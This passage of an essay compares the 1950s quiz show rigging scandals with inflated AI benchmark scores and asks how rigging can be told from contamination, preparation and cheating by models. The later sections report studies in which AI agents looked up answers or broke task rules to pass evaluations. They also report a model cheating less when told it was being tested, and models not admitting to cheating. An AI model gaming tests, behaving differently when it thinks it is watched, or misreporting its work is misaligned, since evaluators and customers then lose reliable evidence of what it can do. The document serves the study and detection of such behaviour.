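| Date | Service | *The $64,000 Question* | *Twenty-One* |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1955 | Nielsen | 47.2 | not yet on the air |
| July 1957 | not named | 26.4 | 22.2 |
| August 1957 | not named | 21.6 | 21.7 |
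| Autumn 1957 | Nielsen | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| September 1958 | Nielsen | off the air until September 21 | no higher than 25.1 |
| October 1958 | Trendex | no figure | 10.9 |

The producers of *The $64,000 Question* responded to the decline by quadrupling the stakes, according to PBS, and a ten-year-old mathematician, Robert Strom, won $224,000. The larger prizes did not bring the audience back for long. Broadcasting (1958) printed a list of the ten most popular programs for the first week of March 1958, and neither *Twenty-One* nor the two $64,000 shows were on it. In early September, Television Digest (1958) noted that no quiz had made Nielsen's top ten in the last three counts, for the first time in several years. *The $64,000 Question* was on its summer break, however, so this is weaker evidence than the March list.

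*Twenty-One* is the best case for the view that exposure drove viewers away. Its rating from Trendex, which polled by telephone, fell by more than two-thirds, from a high of 34.7 to 10.9 by October 1958, according to TIME's *21 Skiddoo*. The magazine doesn't date the high, which presumably came during Van Doren's run in early 1957, so some of the loss must have come before the scandal. But the show still had a Nielsen rating of 27.6 in autumn 1957, and ordinary boredom would probably not have lowered its rating to 10.9 in a year.

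Viewers did not turn against games in general. The panel show *I've Got a Secret* ranked fifth in Nielsen's top ten for September 1958, with a rating of 28.9, according to Television Digest (1958). Half of the top ten were westerns. When Time listed the season's failures that winter, it blamed the quizzes' failure on "singing contestants and sagging ratings", and listed them with variety shows, comedies and a spy series that had failed without any scandal. The big quizzes might well have disappeared by 1960 even if Hilgemeier had never opened the notebook.

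Falling ratings may even have been a cause of the rigging. Abrams, Revlon's former advertising head, blamed the rigging on the sponsor's pressure for ratings. If he was right, a producer who is starting to lose viewers has more reason to cheat and less to lose from being caught.

### The sponsors left first

Viewers had no chance to abandon *Dotto*, because its sponsor and both networks dropped it before the public knew why. CBS replaced the morning version with another quiz, *Top Dollar*, and NBC replaced the evening version with filmed drama. More than $24 million worth of quizzes was scheduled for that autumn, and the industry waited to see how the public would react. The first ratings after *Dotto* were the "hottest attraction" in months for networks and advertisers, according to Broadcasting (1958).

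*The $64,000 Challenge* was the next show to end. Its sponsor, the tobacco company Lorillard, canceled it days before its planned move to NBC on September 18. Television Digest (1958) reported that Lorillard did not mention the rigging charges and said it wanted to reach a more varied audience. The newsletter was skeptical of this explanation, and it is still hard to believe, since Jackson had just gone public with his story about the poem.

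NBC took longer to deal with *Twenty-One*. On October 6 it took over production of Barry and Enright's shows to give the two men time to disprove the charges. They said they would return once they had established their "absolute integrity". NBC already owned the company they were handing over, as Broadcasting (1958) pointed out. On October 16 *Twenty-One* aired for the last time. Its replacement was *Concentration*, another Barry and Enright quiz, with the same sponsor and with Barry as host. According to *TIME*, it was too complicated for anyone to rig. *The $64,000 Question* ended on November 2.

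At least for *Dotto* and the *Challenge*, the sponsors moved faster than the audience did. This is still a kind of market punishment, and in some ways a better one, because a sponsor can act on private information within days. Colgate-Palmolive acted when it saw Hilgemeier's affidavit. But it was protecting its reputation, and it could do that by withdrawing quietly. If no reporter or prosecutor had followed up, viewers would have learned only that a popular program had ended, and the other producers could have kept rigging their shows.

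### What the public thought

Nearly everyone had heard about the scandal. In a survey of about 1,900 adults that the pollster Elmo Roper presented to the FCC in December 1959, 87 percent knew of the investigation. In a Gallup poll for CBS, 92 percent did. People disapproved, but mildly. According to Broadcasting, 64 percent told Roper that the practices were very wrong but were no reason to condemn all of television, while 17 percent saw nothing very wrong and 8 percent thought they were a normal part of show business. Only 4 percent said the practices showed how bad television was.

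Roper also showed people a list of issues and asked which were serious moral problems. Broadcasting reported that rigged quizzes came near the bottom at 41 percent, slightly behind fixed boxing matches. False claims by advertisers were named by 67 percent. Misstating a test score to sell a model is closer to false advertising than to rigging a quiz, so the public might forgive a developer who does it less readily than it forgave the quiz producers.

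Trust in television seems to have held up. If reports of the same story conflicted, 32 percent of respondents said they would believe newspapers and 30 percent television. But 24 percent named newspapers as the least believable medium, and only 9 percent named television. Roper told the FCC that the public had a "pretty sane perspective". Broadcasting's *What Public Really Thinks of TV* (1959) acknowledged that the industry had paid for the survey through the Television Information Office, a new body set up to improve the medium's reputation. The summary was also generous in places. It said that three out of four people were convinced the industry was correcting the publicized abuses, but about half of those people had said it was correcting *only* those abuses.

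The larger weakness is that Roper had not asked these questions before the scandal, so his survey can't show whether trust had fallen. TIME (1959) thought that television's image had never been so tarnished, though magazines competed with television for advertising. The research firm Sindlinger did survey people both just before and just after Van Doren confessed. The share who said the affair had changed their opinion of the industry rose from 18.9 to 50.9 percent, and support for bringing the quizzes back fell from 57.4 to 39.9 percent. Any damage did not last. When Roper repeated the question about conflicting reports in 1961, television led newspapers by 39 percent to 24.

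Most of the public still wanted stricter regulation of programs after the rigging was exposed. In Gallup's poll, 66 percent favored it and 15 percent opposed it, though those in favor preferred the networks to the government as regulators. Only 12 percent of Sindlinger's respondents held the networks most responsible, compared with about 54 percent who named the producers and roughly 18 percent each who named Van Doren and the sponsors.

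### Who paid

The contestants suffered the most visible consequences. Van Doren lost his jobs at NBC and Columbia, and the courts convicted only contestants over *Twenty-One*. Before his confession, 14.7 percent of those who had heard of Van Doren thought Columbia should dismiss him. Afterward, 45.7 percent did, so he lost a good deal of the sympathy that his denials had preserved by telling the truth. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on exposure instead of law, because it gives people a reason to keep lying.

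The producers' careers suffered too, though not always permanently. Macmillan's *Controlling Content* recounts that Barry was nearly ruined but eventually came back with *The Joker's Wild*. Enright worked with him again. Frank Cooper, whose company made *Dotto*, never had another game show as successful. The hosts mostly escaped career damage. Jack Narz of *Dotto* passed a lie-detector test and presented game shows for many years. Lou Cowan, who had created *The $64,000 Question* and gone on to run CBS's television network, had to resign in December 1959, although nobody had shown that he knew about the rigging.

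For the sponsors, the penalty was small or had little to do with dishonesty. Revlon's shares fell nearly 9 percent, from $59.50 to $54.25, in the two days after Van Doren's confession, according to *Broadcasting*, but the company kept the customers it had gained during the quiz years. Sales of Geritol fell back to their earlier level after *Twenty-One* ended, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Quiz Show Scandals*. But that may be because the tonic had lost its best advertisement, which would also have happened if an honest show had gone off the air.

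The networks were better off after the scandals. The industry's profits rose in the year of the hearings, and the networks gained control of programs from the sponsors, although NBC's president called the company as much a victim as the public. Fisher (2011), a dissertation on how the media retold Van Doren's story, argues that business and government institutions improved their images and made money from the affair. This seems right about the networks, which had earned advertising revenue from the rigged shows for three years. When the shows ended, the networks lost little except programs whose audiences were already shrinking.

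The companies that gained most from the rigging generally lost least when it was exposed, because a network still had dozens of other programs to sell, while a contestant had only a personal reputation to rely on. Barry and Enright are a partial exception to the pattern, since they had made a fortune but were then shut out of the industry for years.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. It announced that an "experimental chat version" of the larger one, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, placing it second behind Google's best model. Anyone could download Maverick, but not the experimental version. Meta disclosed in a small note under a chart that it had optimized the tested model for conversation. Within a couple of days, users noticed that the model on the leaderboard, unlike the one they had downloaded, wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis.

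LMArena responded quickly. It said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised clearer rules. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. It then added the version that Meta had released, which ranked around 32nd. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed uneven results on software that still needed adjusting.

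In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun had not run that group, and he was not a neutral witness because he had left to start a company based on a rival approach. Still, his account fits what Meta did. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

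It is hard to tell how much of this was punishment for the score. Programmers who tried Maverick were often disappointed with it, and Meta would probably have reorganized after a weak model even if it had never entered the special version. The score may have made the disappointment worse by raising expectations. It is just as hard to tell how much the scandal hurt the quiz shows' ratings, because the shows were losing their appeal when it arrived. Meta's business as a whole was hardly affected. The company gave Llama away and earned nearly all its money from advertising, and its revenue rose 22 percent in 2025, to about $201 billion.

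The leaderboard prospered as well. LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025, a month after the episode, at a valuation of $600 million. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Its good fortune arguably resembled that of the networks, though LMArena had done more to deserve it, since it published the evidence and corrected the ranking within about a week.

### Other disputed scores

Baidu, the Chinese search company, suffered a more direct penalty in 2015. Its researchers announced an error rate of 4.58 percent on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, narrowly beating Google and Microsoft. The organizers allowed each team two submissions a week to the server that held the answers, but they found that Baidu's team had used about 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. They barred the team from submitting for a year. Baidu apologized and dismissed the team's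 leader, Ren Wu.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small company, HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. Independent testers could not reproduce its scores. Shumer apologized, and a partner who had helped build the model later blamed a programming error for some of the inflated results. People lost interest in the model within days. Shumer's standing recovered, and in February 2026 tens of millions of people viewed his essay about the future of AI.

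OpenAI, by contrast, lost nothing obvious over FrontierMath, either when its funding of the benchmark came out or when the public version of o3 scored far below the announced result. Other cases may have ended in lost contracts that nobody heard about. But in the known cases, the heaviest losses fell on a model whose only selling point was its scores and on an employee his company could do without. Baidu's penalty also required more than exposure, because it came from organizers who had rules and the power to exclude a team.

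### Why AI buyers may react differently

A viewer of *Twenty-One* could not check how much Van Doren knew, but the buyer of an AI model can give it a week's real work and see how it does. Users exposed Llama 4 this way within days, while the rigged quizzes had lasted for years. Such testing makes it harder to profit from a large exaggeration, but it works less well against a small one. If Calder, the imaginary developer with the stolen mathematics problems, claims 64 percent instead of 60, no customer will notice the difference in use.

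Exposure also punishes a developer less when customers can try the product. The quizzes were worth watching only because viewers believed the contest was real, so they lost their reason to watch when they learned it was scripted. A company whose programmers like a model may be annoyed to learn that the developer inflated a score, but it has no such reason to give the model up, because the model still repairs code as well as it did before. Many buyers will never have cared much about the score, since they also rely on colleagues' advice, price and their own trials. This also reduces what a developer can gain by cheating, though a high rank can still attract investors and first-time customers who haven't tried anything yet.

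For exposure to deter Calder, it has to be likely as well as costly. Suppose the stolen problems bring in an extra $10 million, which Calder keeps even if the truth comes out, and that the chance of this happening is one in five. Cheating is then unprofitable only if exposure would cost Calder more than:

$10 million ÷ 0.2 = $50 million

The loss also has to fall on Calder. After *Dotto*, viewers and sponsors became wary of all 23 quizzes the networks were showing or planning, and presumably some of those were honest. If buyers respond to Calder's cheating by trusting every developer's scores a little less, its competitors will bear most of the loss. A developer deciding whether to cheat has no reason to consider its competitors' losses, which is a standard argument for having a law.

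The case for relying on reputation is weakest for safety tests. Customers can learn through ordinary use that a model is bad at mathematics, but not that it could help someone make a pathogen, and some would prefer a model with fewer restrictions. If Calder hid such a skill from the people who decide on its release, the first outsiders to learn of it might be the victims of an attack. They may never have used the model, so they could not punish Calder by cancelling a subscription.

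## Whether rigging can be told from accident, preparation and cheating by the model itself

Customers and courts can punish a developer for rigging a test only if somebody can show that it did. On *Twenty-One* this was easy once insiders talked, because contestants couldn't have memorized a script by accident. But an AI model can pick up the answers to a test without anyone intending it. It can also score well because its developer prepared it thoroughly for that kind of question, or because it found an unintended way around the test. From outside, its score may look the same as one from Calder, the imaginary developer that trained on stolen problems.

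### Training on the answers by mistake

In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutions had to withdraw some of the scores it had just published for a new model, Soofi S. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is the consortium's own account. Benchmarks often have two sets of questions, called splits, one for training and one for testing. The consortium set out to collect the training splits of 25 benchmarks, paraphrase them in English and German, and train the model on the result.

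GPQA contains only test questions, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels a dataset's only split "train" by default. The consortium's software chose files by their labels, so it paraphrased the test questions, including those in GPQA Diamond, and added them to the training data. The consortium then published that data with the model, and outsiders who looked through the data soon recognized the questions.

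The consortium had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent in a late stage of training, a gain of 22 right answers out of 198. But the rise was gradual, and the score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 18.3 points in the same stage. Nobody can now say how much of the GPQA gain was real. The consortium removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison and released a corrected data set.

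There is good evidence that this was an accident. The same mistake put three other tests into the training data, and the consortium had not reported a score on any of them. A cheat would have had no reason to train on tests it didn't plan to use, or to publish the proof. But outsiders know this only because the consortium released its data. Most leading developers don't release theirs, and if Calder blamed its 64 percent on a mislabeled file, nobody outside the company could check.

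Test questions also get into training data without any mistake as clear as this one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. Developers usually filter out test questions by searching for n-grams, runs of consecutive words that also appear in the test, which finds copies but can miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared four benchmarks with 1 percent of the data from Olmo 3's main training stage and all the data from the later stages. For the two programming benchmarks, another AI model then judged whether a sample of the closest matches were the same problem.

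Researchers searching AI training data found equivalents for 78 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. They found no duplicates of a set of murder mysteries. The CodeForces figure may include problems that only partly overlap with those in the test, because the AI judge could count these as equivalent. But the full training data probably contains many duplicates that a 1 percent sample missed. Much of the duplication may be accidental, since programmers often set one another the same exercises and could easily write a matching problem without having seen the test.

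The copies may also have raised the model's score less than one would expect. Olmo 3 solved 28.4 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles before its final training stage, whose data contained the copies, and 32.9 percent afterward. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise. But the model had by then trained on about half the puzzles and still solved only a third, so it cannot have memorized most of them. A search of the training data can prove that a model was trained on test questions without showing how much this raised its score.

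If the law punished contamination whatever its cause, the Soofi consortium and the Allen Institute would both be offenders, and the evidence against them would be data they chose to publish. Developers who kept their data secret would be much safer. That is a strong reason to require intent, even though intent is harder to prove.

### Where study ends

The Soofi consortium deliberately and openly paraphrased the real training splits. Few people would call that cheating, because benchmark authors publish training splits for this use, much as schools hand out old exam papers. But it does prepare a model for particular tests. The producers of *The $64,000 Question* created a similar match by choosing questions to suit the contestant. In both cases the match is closer than the audience assumes, so the audience overestimates what the contestant knows or what the model can do.

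Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, its score rose by about 20 percent on both halves, including the one it had never seen, so it had not simply memorized answers. But its scores on related benchmarks typically did not improve, so the higher score was misleading as a measure of general skill in logic or programming.

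Joyce Brothers passed a check of this kind when the producers tried to stump her with questions about referees. They had unintentionally tested whether she had learned the subject or only the likely questions.

An evaluator can do the same with a second test of the same skill. On HumanEval, Soofi S scored 73.8 percent and Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, scored 72.2 percent. On LBPP, a programming test that takes contamination into account, Soofi S scored 31.0 percent and Nemotron 38.1 percent. Training that suited Soofi S to the more familiar test could explain the reversal, but so could chance or a different mix of problems.

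If Calder had stolen nothing, training on textbooks, old competition papers or practice problems that the evaluator had released to everyone would plainly be study. But Calder might secretly train its model on 5,000 new problems that it had paid mathematicians to write in the style of the test, and then advertise the model as the best at mathematics. A literal reading of section 509's "special and secret assistance" might cover those problems, because no rival would have them and Calder would have hidden them.

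The same reading would cover a quiz contestant who hired a tutor and did not mention it. Surely nobody would call that rigging, because the tutor does not know the questions, as Freedman did when he coached Van Doren. The most workable rule is therefore to bar anyone who has seen the withheld questions from helping to prepare the model. A limit on how closely practice problems could resemble the test would be much harder to apply, because a developer could not tell in advance how much resemblance was too much.

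This rule is hard to enforce when the developer holds the questions legitimately, as OpenAI holds most of FrontierMath. If one team keeps the questions for testing and another commissions practice problems, a casual hint from the first team to the second could turn preparation into rigging. The company could at least record who has opened the questions and keep those people from working on training data.

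Secret practice can mislead customers even when it isn't rigging. If Calder's score rose ten points on this test but not at all on others, its claim to be the best at mathematics would be doubtful, and the FTC would not have to prove that Calder meant to deceive anyone. Calder could mostly avoid the problem by disclosing next to the score that it had trained on problems written to resemble the test.

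### When the model cheats

Many tests now let a model work as an agent, using software tools and sometimes the internet over many steps. This gives it ways to get the right result without doing the task. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a model that passes by cheating gets the same reward as one that does the work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by models in its own tests of hacking skills, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. It published the results in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models tried to cheat. Over 475 runs of each model, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent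 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

These rates are minimums, because an AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. AISI's staff read the logs by hand before publishing a result, so the rates don't imply equally large errors in its published scores. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the differences between models depend heavily on how each developer trains them. In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around this that it set off a security alert.

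The security company Dreadnode found much higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges whose solutions are available online. Each model had web search and was given every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not look for the solution, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers dropped one model's results under the second set because the model stopped without attempting the tasks.

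| Instruction | Tasks passed | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 | 33.0% |
| Rule against cheating | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 | 18.6% |
| Rule with threat of failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 | 8.5% |

The 37.1 percent comes from runs in which nobody had told the models not to look up the answers. Looking them up ruins the test, even if some people would call it resourceful, and 21 of the 22 models did it at least once. But 11 passes still involved cheating under the strictest rule, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the cheating.

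Cheating probably inflated the scores less than the share of passes involving it suggests. With no rule against cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but cheated on eight, so Kouremetis and colleagues say its score was five times too high. When they told it not to cheat, it passed 11 tasks, nine of them honestly. It could evidently solve most of these problems and had cheated because a shortcut was available. Under the strictest rule, all 22 models together passed 174 tasks honestly. If that is their real ability, the 210 passes with no rule overstated it by about 21 percent. The overstatement would be 59 percent if the 210 were compared with the 132 honest passes from the same runs.

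The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found almost no cheating on the same benchmark. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the center's past logs and found that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench runs. This is a share of all runs, not of passes. Counted in the same way, Dreadnode's figure with no rule is:

78 / (22 × 23) = 78 / 506 ≈ 15.4%

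With the strictest rule, the rate is 11 out of 506, or 2.2 percent. So the different ways of counting and the missing rule explain much of the gap, but not all. Dreadnode also counted any pass in which the model had cheated, whereas the center's figure covers only solutions due to cheating. On one of the center's own tests, the rate was 4.8 percent, so the rate also depends on the benchmark.

A small change in the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat as much as the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94 percent also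 cheated.

The newest models from some developers appear to cheat less. In December 2026 the safety testing company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Gray Swan and AISI used different tasks, so the difference between 14.1 and 0.8 percent doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models have improved. But the large differences between models on the same tasks suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

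One small experiment raises a doubt about such low rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, it may do little harm to an ordinary benchmark, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test will produce honest scores, but it is a serious problem for a safety test, which is supposed to predict how the model behaves elsewhere.

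### What the developer knew

Section 509 punishes people who set out to deceive the public, but a model can cheat without any person intending to deceive. Nobody at OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to look up the answers to Dreadnode's tasks, and a court can't fine or imprison a model, whatever its motives. AISI says it uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive. The blog post *why do models task game* gives some reason to think that more than misunderstanding is involved, since it found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether it games a task.

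The developer's position changes once it knows. Suppose Calder's model passes 350 of the 500 tasks in a programming test, and Calder's engineers then read the logs and find that it looked up the published repair in 50 of them. Without those passes, its score would be:

(350 − 50) / 500 = 60%

Calder deceives nobody if it reports 60 percent, or if it reports 70 percent and says clearly what the logs showed. If its managers read the engineers' memo and announce 70 percent without that explanation, they are deliberately deceiving customers, and it hardly matters that the cheating began with the model.

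A law modeled on section 509 would probably cover those managers under its ban on schemes, because people decided to count the 50 runs. The clause on producers and sponsors who have reason to suspect rigging would fit less well, since it applies when "any person" has rigged the contest, and a model is not a person.

Calder could also deliberately avoid reading the logs. Vaid's experiments suggest that a careless instruction can make many models cheat, so a developer could get an inflated score without asking anyone for it, much as Revlon influenced who stayed on the show by reading out the ratings. No large developer can plausibly claim by now not to know that models sometimes cheat, but knowing this is not the same as meaning to deceive people about a particular score. The FTC's rule that a company must have evidence before it makes a claim fits this case better, because a developer that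 hasn't checked its logs arguably lacks that evidence.

Which tests a developer checks for cheating may also reveal its intentions. A model that cheats on a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, which can delay its release, so the developer has a strong reason to check. It has less reason to check the tests it uses in advertising, where cheating makes the model look better. A developer that searched the logs of its hacking tests but not those of its advertised tests would have trouble explaining why.

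Failing to check isn't always self-serving, though. Kouremetis and colleagues criticize Anthropic because it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of Cybench without checking the logs for cheating. An inflated score on a hacking test would have done Anthropic little good. The score was also probably close to accurate, since the model passed 18 of Dreadnode's 23 tasks under the strictest rule and cheated on only one of them.

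### Finding an inflated score

An evaluator can check whether a model has memorized a public test by writing a private version with new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was almost 10 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to *What is a benchmark?*.

The comparison means little unless the two versions are equally hard. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws and 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have remembered published accounts of the old flaws, but the new ones may also be harder to exploit.

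A well-matched private copy of a benchmark can expose memorized answers, but the Olmo 3 experiment implies that it can miss narrow preparation. If training on one half of a benchmark raises the score on the other half just as much, the evaluator will find no gap between them, although both scores are inflated. To detect narrow preparation, the evaluator needs a different test of the same skill, as when the producers asked Brothers about referees.

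Searching the training data is more direct, but outsiders can do it only if the developer publishes the data or an investigator can demand it. The search method also matters. The Soofi consortium has promised to screen future training data for n-grams that overlap with its tests, but such a filter could easily have missed the paraphrased GPQA questions. Its other remedy, an approved list of the files it may use from each benchmark, addresses the actual mistake.

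For cheating by the model itself, the best evidence is usually the log of the run. Kouremetis and colleagues checked each log in four steps:

1. An AI model read the whole log and decided whether the tested model had cheated.
2. A simple program searched the log for suspicious commands and web searches.
3. Where the two disagreed, the AI model looked again at the action in question.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked a sample of the less certain verdicts.

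They added the later steps after finding that the AI reader missed things in logs of more than 100 messages. The average log in the study had about 111, and the runs produced about 168,000 messages in total, far more than a small team could read closely.

It would be easier to ask the model whether it cheated, but AISI found that models did not reliably admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts that software can detect when a model takes them, so nobody has to interpret a log. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but it doesn't cover any others the model may find.

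### An audit that could not settle the question

A careful investigation can still be inconclusive. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine test setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each setup, they asked whether a model could have trained on the answers, looked them up during the test, or got them from the test software itself. They could not rule out any of these 27 possible routes, partly because they treated missing evidence as unknown rather than as a sign of safety.

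They confirmed a leak in only four of the nine setups, and in all four it came through the test software. In a separate check on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, seven of their 40 web searches led directly to the answer. A model with internet access could therefore have found those answers, but the check doesn't show whether any model did.

They then tested whether two models remembered SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a description of a bug, but not the code, and asked which files the programmers had changed to fix the bug. A model that had memorized the benchmark should do better on those bugs than on similar bugs from the same project that weren't in the benchmark. The researchers paired 199 benchmark bugs with outside ones, then discarded almost half the pairs, mostly because one of the descriptions gave the answer away.

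In the 100 pairs that remained, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71 percent of the benchmark bugs and 61 percent of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ten-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was seven points, with an interval from −7 to +21. Both gaps would be expected if the models remembered some of the benchmark, but they could also be due to chance.

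A larger sample would help, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks. If every task had a suitable partner and half the pairs again proved unusable, about 250 would be left. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so its half-width would fall from 13 points to:

13 × √(100 / 250) ≈ 8.2 points

With an interval that wide, a true gap of ten points would be statistically significant only about two times in three. The researchers also tried a more direct test, asking the model to reproduce the original repair. They could not rely on their scoring program, because both matches it reported for DeepSeek's answers were false.

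A prosecutor could not build a case on a gap that might be zero. Even a clear gap would not show how the answers had reached the model, since a mislabeled file and a stolen one can have the same effect on the score. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out who chose the file and what they thought was in it. That takes training records, internal messages or an insider with evidence as good as Snodgrass's sealed letter. Honest companies have a good reason to record where each training file came from and who approved it, because those records can show that a mistake was innocent.
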